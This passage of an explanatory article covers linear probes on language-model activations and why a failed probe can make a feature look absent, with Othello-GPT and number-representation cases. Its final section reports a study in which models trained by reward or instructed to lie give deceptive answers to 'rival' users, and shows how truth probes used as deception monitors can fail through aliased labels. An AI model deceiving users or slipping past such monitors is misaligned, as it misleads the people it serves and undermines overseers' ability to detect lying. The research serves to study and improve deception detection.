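# How the choice of token, labels and layer can make a feature of a language model look absent

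## What a probe measures, and what a failed probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether the network represents some property. In a language model, the property may be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this statement true?) or about the model itself (will it answer this question wrongly?). If the probe predicts the property well on new texts, researchers usually conclude that the model represents it. If the probe does no better than guessing, the model may still represent the property. Each probe reads activations at a particular token and layer and learns from a particular set of labels, and a poor choice of any of these can make the probe fail on a property that would be easy to detect with a different choice.

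### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, and the most common kind learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token it is. Each layer then adds to the vector, partly by bringing in information from other tokens (attention) and partly by processing each token's vector on its own. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, and most probes read a single activation.

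Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations depend only on those tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this fact to reconstruct prompts from activations. In "The film was not good", no activation at "film" can contain the verdict, at any layer, because the verdict comes later in the sentence, but an activation at "good" can. A typical probe reads only one of the 1,600 activations that a 32-layer model produces for a 50-token text.

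### Training a linear probe

Suppose the feature (the property that the activations may represent) is whether a film review is favourable. The researcher collects reviews and gives each a label y, 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. She runs every review through the model and stores h, the activation at one token, say the last, and one layer, say the sixteenth. Then she fits

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

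The vector w has as many entries as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, which measures how far h extends in the direction w. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which is taken as the probability that the review is favourable. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), usually with a penalty on large values of w, since h may contain more numbers than there are reviews. The language model stays fixed. A linear probe can therefore only divide the space of activations in two with a flat boundary.

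A probe must be scored on held-out examples, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit its training set even if the feature is absent. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for instance, splits a dataset of 2,000 sentences into 1,600 for fitting and 400 for scoring. The experimenters also fit probes on shuffled labels, and they count a probe as successful only if it scores higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by a margin that is statistically significant and averages at least 5 per cent. "At chance" then means that a probe's score is indistinguishable from that of a probe fitted on shuffled labels.

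Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed.

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the unfavourable reviews from that of the favourable ones. The result is called the difference-in-means direction. Researchers often use it for steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model is running and watching whether the output changes. Steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes, which a probe cannot test.

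A researcher who doesn't know where to look can train many probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained one for every combination of layer and token position after the instruction, picked one, and ran it on the test set once. Running only the chosen probe on the test set matters because the best of several hundred probes will look good on some data by luck.

### The argument from a failed probe

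Some researchers have argued that if a probe for a feature performs no better than chance, the model does not represent that feature, because the probe would beat chance if it did. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, quotes early examples of this reasoning. Hupkes and colleagues wrote in 2018 that low accuracy suggests the information is not in the hidden state. Adi and colleagues had said much the same in 2017, but allowed that the property might be there and just not encoded in a useful way.

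The logic is valid. The trouble is in the opening "if", which holds only when all of these do:

- The information has reached the token that the probe reads.
- The labels describe the feature in the terms that the model uses, and they are mostly correct. (A model of the board game Othello looked as if it lacked a linear representation of the board until researchers relabelled the pieces.)
- The chosen layer is one where the feature is readable.
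- The probe has a form that can pick up the feature's geometry.
- There are enough examples, and enough of them carry the signal.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) reach a similar list by a different route in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, and they argue that any such claim is well defined only for a given model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. A null result has the same limits. The fitting procedure also belongs on the list. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, class imbalance and the way the data are split can all change a probe's score.

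Data is the easiest of these to underrate. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyzes its effect mathematically, using the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model encodes gender. Her probe reaches an AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The same probe on the same model gets 0.70 on a realistic corpus, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic markers.

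Most of that fall is arithmetic. Let α be the fraction of texts that carry a marker, and suppose that marked texts form two clusters with the neutral texts midway between them. Hai and Li prove that the best possible AUROC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where s is the distance between the clusters relative to their spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms correspond to three kinds of pair. When both texts carry a marker, a good probe ranks them correctly. When one does, it still mostly can. When neither does, it can only toss a coin. With α = 0.3 and clusters so far apart that both values of Φ are 1, the total is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, and a more powerful probe cannot beat that ceiling, because the neutral texts contain nothing to find.

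Sample size also determines whether a probe can detect a weak signal. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the formula Hai and Li use gives AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.058 under pure chance. A score of 0.55 is within one standard deviation of chance, so it is compatible with either no signal or a weak one. Their detection threshold for α is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so finding a marker that is half as common takes four times as much data. Below the threshold, they say, the auditor should report "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". The formulas assume bell-shaped clusters, which real activations only approximate, but the predicted curves held for six open-weight models and four kinds of bias.

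### Four claims behind one null result

People who report that a model "doesn't represent" something may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

The strongest conclusion one could draw from a failed probe, that the information is nowhere in the activations, is nearly always false for anything the text itself determines. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only transformers (the next-word predictors described above), two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between these activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. At least one choice of weights separates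 the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights separate them with probability one. The paper also proves that gradient descent does not undo this. In a comparison of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, the researchers found no two with the same activation. Their algorithm also recovered 20-token prompts without error from the activations of every token at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

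The theorem does not guarantee that a probe can use the differences between prompts. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart, and a probe trained on a few hundred noisy examples could not be expected to use a difference that small. The theorem also does not cover tokens that come later. An activation early in a text really does lack whatever only the later words reveal.

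A weaker claim is that the information is in the activation but a linear probe cannot read it. Lee and colleagues list several features that researchers have found in curved arrangements. One is token position in a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer), which Csordás and colleagues found in concentric shells. No flat boundary separates an inner shell from the one around it. A linear probe may also fail to read features that the model stores as directions when there are very many of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate properties, and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve.

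A probe can also fail because the feature is readable somewhere else, such as at another token, in another layer, or in another part of the same vector. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives an example of the last case. The task was to tell which of ten languages a word came from, so chance was 0.1. One probe used only the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation in the activations, which is a common way to compress them. Its score fell to about 0.09 in the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model. In those same layers, a probe on the remaining directions scored at least 0.99. A probe on the whole vector never scored below 0.96 at any layer of any model. A researcher who had compressed the activations first could have wrongly concluded that the middle layers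 of these models don't represent which language a word is from. The compressed probe worked at every layer of two other model families, OPT and XGLM, so testing it on one family doesn't show whether it will work on another.

The remaining claim is that the feature is readable but the model does not use it. A failed probe cannot support this claim, because showing that the feature is readable takes a successful probe. The claim arises when the model's output does not reflect the feature or when an intervention has no effect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the model had lost the answer.

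Researchers often intervene on a model by deleting the direction that a probe has found, and treat an unchanged output as proof that the model didn't need the feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting that one direction doesn't remove the information the probe had read, so the result isn't evidence for or against the model needing the feature. When the experimenters erased the whole subspace that carried the information, they found that the representations the probe could read did matter in their models. In every pretrained model they tested, the layer where the probe was most accurate was different from the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

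### What should "present" mean?

Whether a failed linear probe counts against a feature depends on what one wants the word "present" to cover, and researchers have disagreed about that for years. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take it in the sense of information theory. The information that a representation R holds about a feature T is

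I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

the uncertainty about T beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can calculate the last term directly. But a probe's expected log loss is never smaller than that term, so every probe yields a lower bound on the information, and a better probe yields a tighter one. Hence their advice to use the best-performing probe available, however complex. If they are right, a failed probe has very little force. It puts the lower bound near zero, which is compatible with any amount of information at all.

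Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so no experiment is needed to find out whether the information is there. They had to assume uniqueness for BERT, the model they studied, but Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a version of it for decoder-only models.

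In their own experiments, the researchers compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and not on the sentence, for part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. By the same theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's. Yet in six of the languages BERT's estimated advantage was zero or negative, although the researchers had trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to limited training data. So even strong probes missed information that, on their assumptions, had to be present.

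Defenders of simple probes answer that information nobody can extract is of little interest. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They make the idea precise by fixing a family V of permitted predictors and defining usable information as how much the best log loss achievable within V falls when the predictor sees the representation. This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and essentially what a linear probe measures if V contains only linear functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a feature encoded in a highly nonlinear way then has high total information but low usable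 information.

Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase mutual information. Similarly, the first layer of a model already has the words, and later layers put what follows from them into a form that is easy to read. A very powerful probe on an early layer might do that processing itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than the model's. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises this objection to unrestricted probes, while granting that linear ones miss real structure, with syntax as the standard example. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that the field should turn to "ease of extraction", so the two camps are closer than they seem.

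In many studies, the choice between linear and nonlinear probes makes little difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used both. The nonlinear probes were more accurate, but the ranking of the models and the rise and fall in accuracy across layers stayed the same. This is reassuring for comparisons between models or layers, but less so for a null result, because a modest gain in accuracy could raise a score from chance to above chance.

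A successful linear probe shows that a feature is easy to read, but it doesn't show that training put the feature there. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Yet the variables accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network's activations, compared with over 99 per cent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. This was a simulation, and the pretrained models they went on to test were vision models, but Belinkov describes similar findings with randomised language models.

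When judging a null result, it is more useful to ask whether a feature is easy to read out than whether it is totally absent, because total absence is rarely in question. From here on, a feature is present in a model if a simple readout, normally a linear one, can recover it on held-out examples from some token and some layer. A null result is a probe that performs at chance or a steering vector that has no effect. An apparent absence is a null result for a feature that another measurement shows to be present.

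## Labels that describe the feature differently from the model

A researcher has to choose labels before she chooses a token or a layer, and her labels may describe the feature differently from how the model represents it. The best-documented case is a small model of the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell its current colour.

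Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, and each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can move. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board, rules or colours. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and trained a new model, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

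Legal moves are much easier to work out from the state of the board, so Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than linear probes on a network with random weights (26.7 to 28.9 per cent). Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. On the random network they were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probes' own computation could not explain the low error on the trained model. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

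They also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and then had the model predict the next move. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board and counted the mistakes. The model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that legal play cannot produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

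*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model with different labels. It labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the layers both papers report. Li and colleagues published error rates, which are converted to accuracy here.

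| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
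| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe beats even the nonlinear colour probe at every layer. The labels also made steering simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the older gradient method. They also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) that attended only to every other move, as one would expect if the model separates its moves into "mine" and "yours". Later work on Othello-GPT, such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*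 (2026), starts from these labels.

### Why the colour labels failed

A disc's colour depends on two things, whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | black | white |
| Yours | white | black |

This pattern is an exclusive-or, because a disc is black when exactly one of "it is mine" and "white is to move" is true. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m × t.

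Now suppose the model has a "mine" direction u, so that an activation h extends along it by h·u = a·m plus some noise. The average of h·u over all black discs is

a × [P(black to move | disc is black) − P(white to move | disc is black)].

If black discs turn up equally often on both players' turns, the two probabilities are both one half and the average for black discs is zero. The average for white discs is zero for the same reason. Black discs form two groups, far from zero on opposite sides, and so do white discs. Pooling odd and even moves makes the two averages equal, so the difference-in-means direction has no component along u.

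Giving the probe the turn as well doesn't help. Its score for a disc is then w₁m + w₂t + b. For the two kinds of black disc, m and t are both +1 or both −1, so their scores add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two kinds of white disc. No choice of weights can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative, because 2b would have to be positive and negative at once. The probe could still get three of the four cases right. But if the four cases are equally common, the log loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero, so a probe trained in the usual way gives every disc an even chance of being black.

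A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts. In an earlier write-up of the discovery, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) suggests that the successful probes of Li and colleagues read "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and computed the exclusive-or themselves.

The size of the failure fits this explanation. Whether a square is empty is easy to read, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues read it with 98.9 per cent accuracy straight after the first layer's attention step. If half the squares are empty and the probe gets all of those right, and it guesses the colour of the rest, its accuracy will be

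0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The published figures are 74.4 to 75.0 per cent. This calculation appears in neither paper, and the match is slightly closer than it should be. After k moves, 60 − k of the 64 squares are empty, which averages 47 per cent over the 59 positions that the model is given in a full game. That lowers the prediction to 73.4 per cent, and the linear colour probes in the two papers scored between one and six points higher than that. One likely reason is that a linear probe can use the turn as a weak clue to colour, because the player who has just moved has gained at least two discs and the opponent has lost at least one.

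An accuracy of 75 per cent on a choice among three options looks respectable, but nearly all of it comes from knowing which squares are occupied. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score that simple facts about the input already make possible, and reanalyses the Othello studies among others. If the simple fact is which squares have been played, the floor is about 73 per cent and the linear colour probe is barely above it. The random network of Li and colleagues supports this reading, since linear probes on it scored 71 to 73 per cent. (Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37 per cent for theirs, so the two set-ups must have differed.)

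The derivation assumes that the model has no separate direction for colour. If the network had computed the exclusive-or and stored the result as its own direction, the colour labels would have worked. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in language models. In the toy network that the paper studies, reading the exclusive-or takes much larger weights than reading either feature, so a probe that strongly penalises large weights might miss it. The algebra therefore explains why the colour probe failed on Othello-GPT, but predicting the failure would also have required knowing what the model stores.

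### Numbers as quantities and numbers as digits

In a second case, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's value from a language model's activations. The predictions correlated well with the true values but were rarely exact. This suggested that models represent numbers only approximately, which would also explain their arithmetic mistakes.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes models make in addition. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. It tends to get one digit wrong and the others right. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its errors were in a single digit, and often not the last one. A model that worked with noisy quantities would mostly give answers close to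 the correct sum.

So they changed the target from the value to the digits. They assigned each digit d to a point on a circle,

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

and trained a linear map from the activation to the two coordinates. The angle of the predicted point then gives the digit. The data were the numbers up to 2,000, with 200 held out. The probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When the researchers placed the whole value on one circle with 2,000 positions, accuracy was below 1 per cent. The map from activations to coordinates was linear both times, and only the target differed.

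A little arithmetic shows how a probe for the value can correlate well with the answer and still almost never hit it. On the circle, 9 is next to 0. If a model stored a digit only as a position on such a circle, the best linear prediction of the digit would have a correlation of 0.80 with the truth and a typical error of about 1.7. For the hundreds digit, that means missing by about 170. (This is a calculation for an idealised circle. Real models may also store a number's rough size.)

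Steering gave weaker support here than it did for Othello. Reversing the signs of both coordinates moves a point to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry, so doing this for the tens digit of 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva tried this while Llama 3 8B was completing prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". The output was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. Steering along a direction for the number's value produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. The model evidently uses the digit circles, but Levy and Geva say it may also have other representations of the same number.

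Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four descriptions of number embeddings, the vectors a model starts with before any layer has acted. They studied models of 1 to 72 billion parameters that have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. One probe predicted the number's value, another its logarithm, a third its binary digits, and the last matched the embedding to a set of sine and cosine waves of different periods. Because each number has only one embedding, the researchers had to test the probes on numbers left out of the probes' training data. The wave probe consistently beat the other three and was nearly perfect on most of the models.

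The result also holds beyond the embeddings. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues fitted wave probes at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences on topics such as cooking and medicine. Accuracy was over 80 per cent in all but two cases. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sums of three-digit numbers. Its linear probes did poorly in deeper layers where other probes recovered the model's answer with high accuracy.

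Descriptions in terms of digits and waves can both succeed because they are partly equivalent. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 327, so it depends only on the last digit and is the same thing as the circle for that digit.

### How to look for a better description

The remedy is to write several descriptions of the feature and fit a probe to each, using the same data, layers and type of probe. Thinking of the descriptions is the hard part, but symmetry can suggest some. If every disc in Othello changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a model that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn each rule only once. The model's mistakes can also suggest descriptions, as they did for Levy and Geva.

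Individual neurons can also suggest which labels to use. Nanda found a neuron in layer 5 of Othello-GPT that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was to move. This suggested the new labels before he had trained any probes. Tokenization is a less reliable guide. Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3 8B has one token for each number up to 999, yet Levy and Geva found digit circles in both.

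Fitting the original labels separately within subgroups can reveal the problem even if nobody has thought of the right description. When only black is to move, t is always +1 and c = m, so the exclusive-or disappears. Nanda trained one colour probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Each was nearly perfect on its own set, and worked reasonably well on the other once he reversed its output. If probes succeed within each subgroup and reverse between them, but a single probe fails on both together, that is strong evidence that the labels combine the model's feature with whatever separates the subgroups. "Black" and "mine" agree on every odd move, so only comparing the subgroups shows which one the model uses. The researcher has to guess what to split by, and each probe gets only part of the data, which matters if the signal is weak.

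A large gap between nonlinear and linear probes is another sign that the labels may describe the feature differently from the model. In tests by Nanda and colleagues at layer 6 of Othello-GPT, the nonlinear colour probe scored 98.7 per cent and the linear one 74.8 per cent. With new labels, a linear probe was enough. The gap can have other causes. The nonlinear probe may be computing the feature itself rather than reading it from the model, which is why the comparison with a random network matters. Or the model may store the feature in a curved form, as with syntax, and relabelling may not make it linear.

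A large gap between how well nonlinear and linear probes fit is a good reason to look for another description of the feature, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that the labels are right. According to Štefánik and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that nonlinear probes for the value of a number fitted no better than linear ones. Anyone relying on the gap would have kept the value as the target, even though it was the wrong one.

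### Will some description always fit?

One objection is that a researcher who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that works. This objection has some merit, because Kutluozen and colleagues got a near-perfect linear fit even from a random network.

Luck is the easier part of the objection to answer, because scoring only the chosen description on the test set removes most of its effect. Descriptions are also harder to fit than the objection suggests. Levy and Geva tried every base from 2 to 14, as well as 1,000 and 2,000. Base 10 scored above 0.9, base 5 did fairly well, and the others typically stayed below 0.2. Kadlčík and colleagues trained their probes on shuffled embeddings and on random vectors, and accuracy fell to zero in both cases. On Othello-GPT, the improvement from 75 to 99 per cent, measured on 1,000 held-out games, is far too large to come from luck in choosing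 between two sets of labels.

A more serious worry is that the rule for producing the new labels may do computation that is then credited to the model. If the rule is complicated enough, almost any simple trace of the input will predict the labels. The Othello labels raise little suspicion here, because changing "black" to "mine" requires only knowing whose turn it is, so the rule just reverses the labels on every other move. A description that needed a page of code would deserve more doubt.

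The best protection is evidence from outside the probe, and Othello-GPT has a good deal of it. The neuron gave evidence for the labels before any probe did, and adding the resulting directions changed the predicted moves as it should. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had also predicted that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a nonlinear one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for duplicates by training a probe with 99.4 per cent accuracy at layer 5, removing its directions from the activations and training another. The new probe scored 33 per cent, which the paper takes as chance, so the model does not seem to keep a second linear copy of the board at that layer.

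The case for digit circles is weaker, because steering them rarely produced the exact number. Kadlčík and colleagues tested the wave description of embeddings in one small experiment. Their probe misread four number tokens in Llama 3 1B. When they adjusted those tokens' embeddings to fit the wave pattern, errors on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This suggests that the pattern affects how the model adds, though they describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale.

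Even with good evidence for a description, calling a representation "linear" or "nonlinear" depends partly on the researcher's choice of words. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear one of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, Othello-GPT's representation is nonlinear in colour and linear in ownership, so the result of Nanda and colleagues doesn't contradict that of Li and colleagues.

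A report of a null result should therefore list the descriptions that failed. OLMo 2 32B was the exception in the study by Kadlčík and colleagues. Its number embeddings barely follow the wave pattern, and the wave probe did poorly on them, yet the model gets 99.95 per cent of additions right. Either its embeddings follow a pattern that none of the four probes could detect, or they follow no general pattern and the model has learned to handle each number separately.

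## Labels that fit two features at once, and labels that are partly wrong

Labels can describe a feature in the same terms as the model and still mislead, if a second feature would get the same labels on every training example. For example, "black" and "mine" get the same labels on the odd moves of an Othello game. This is called aliasing, and it means the probe could be detecting either feature. The probe passes any test on similar data, because the two features agree there too, and fails only where they differ. When it fails, a researcher who thinks it detects the first feature may conclude that the model no longer has that feature. This mistake is easy to make with a truth probe on a model that has learned to deceive.

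### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which two features always agree in one half of the data and always disagree in the other. The system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well gives an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial. Each trial gets four labels. These are the labels when the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1:

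| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | the value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | whether the prescribed letter is first (0) or second (1) alphabetically | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | the model's own answer, decoded | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Because the code changes, the letter is almost independent of the prescribed answer. If the code were fixed, the letter would be a third feature that matched the other two on every ally trial.

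Some models learned the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They gained 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, they gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful one. Other models only received an instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained logistic-regression probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

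Suppose we train a probe on ally trials with truth as the label. The prescribed answer matches the truth on every one of these trials, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same labels. Fitting uses only activations and labels, so the two probes would end up with exactly the same weights. More ally trials can't show whether the probe detects truth or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let s be the probe's score, x₁ a random rival trial with the flag at 1, and x₀ one with the flag at 0. Ignoring ties, the AUROC for truth is

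P(s(x₁) > s(x₀)).

For the prescribed answer, the trials with the flag at 0 are the positive ones, so the AUROC is

P(s(x₀) > s(x₁)).

For every pair, either one of these two events occurs or there is a tie, which counts as half in both. The two AUROCs therefore add up to one. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model at any layer. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, and it is not evidence that the truth feature has disappeared.

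### Training the probe on both kinds of trial

To separate the labels, Jayabahu trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together. The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 in all three. It reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there to the end, whereas in one run the ally-trained probe fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. In reward-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ally-trained probes scored 0.056 and 0.023, and the probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

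The truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, just as a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is. If the final layer held only the prescribed answer and the role, as two separate directions, a linear probe trained on both kinds of trial would have failed, as the colour probe did. The probe scored perfectly, so the truth can be read linearly from that layer, separately from the answer and the role.

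When two features are aliased, a probe can follow either one. Another Llama-3.1-8B model and a Mistral-7B model learned to give every rival the same answer, regardless of the flag. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, so the probes mostly followed the truth there. The models' deception rates of 0.465 and 0.535 could be mistaken for occasional lying, but a constant answer to a random bit is false about half the time. Jayabahu recommends reporting the deception rate separately for each value of the bit, which reveals the constant answer.

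The better of the two probes was trained on about 700 trials and the other on about 350, and the extra trials were labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal amounts of data, so the result shows that the truth is readable but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Training the better probe also requires labelled examples of deception, which the monitor of a model that nobody has yet caught lying would lack.

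A more serious limit is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. Jayabahu tried a version in which the prompt gives two quantities and a rule, such as "1 if P is holding fewer than Q", so that the model has to infer the bit. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the probe for the inferred bit was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect from layer 24. Probes for the two ingredients (which quantity is larger, and which way the rule runs) were already perfect at layers 8 and 16. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But the model deceived rivals on only 54.5 per cent of trials, and three attempts to teach this version by reward failed, so there is no equivalent of the main result for an inferred bit.

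In the same version of the game, an aliased probe reversed completely. When Jayabahu used only one direction of the rule in training, the bit depended only on whether the first quantity was larger. A probe trained on those prompts had an AUROC of 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 on prompts with the opposite rule.

Two other groups have reported deception probes with below-chance AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains either result, and did not try to reproduce them. Those groups used different labels and data, and a model's representations may also really change during training.

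### Frozen and refitted probes

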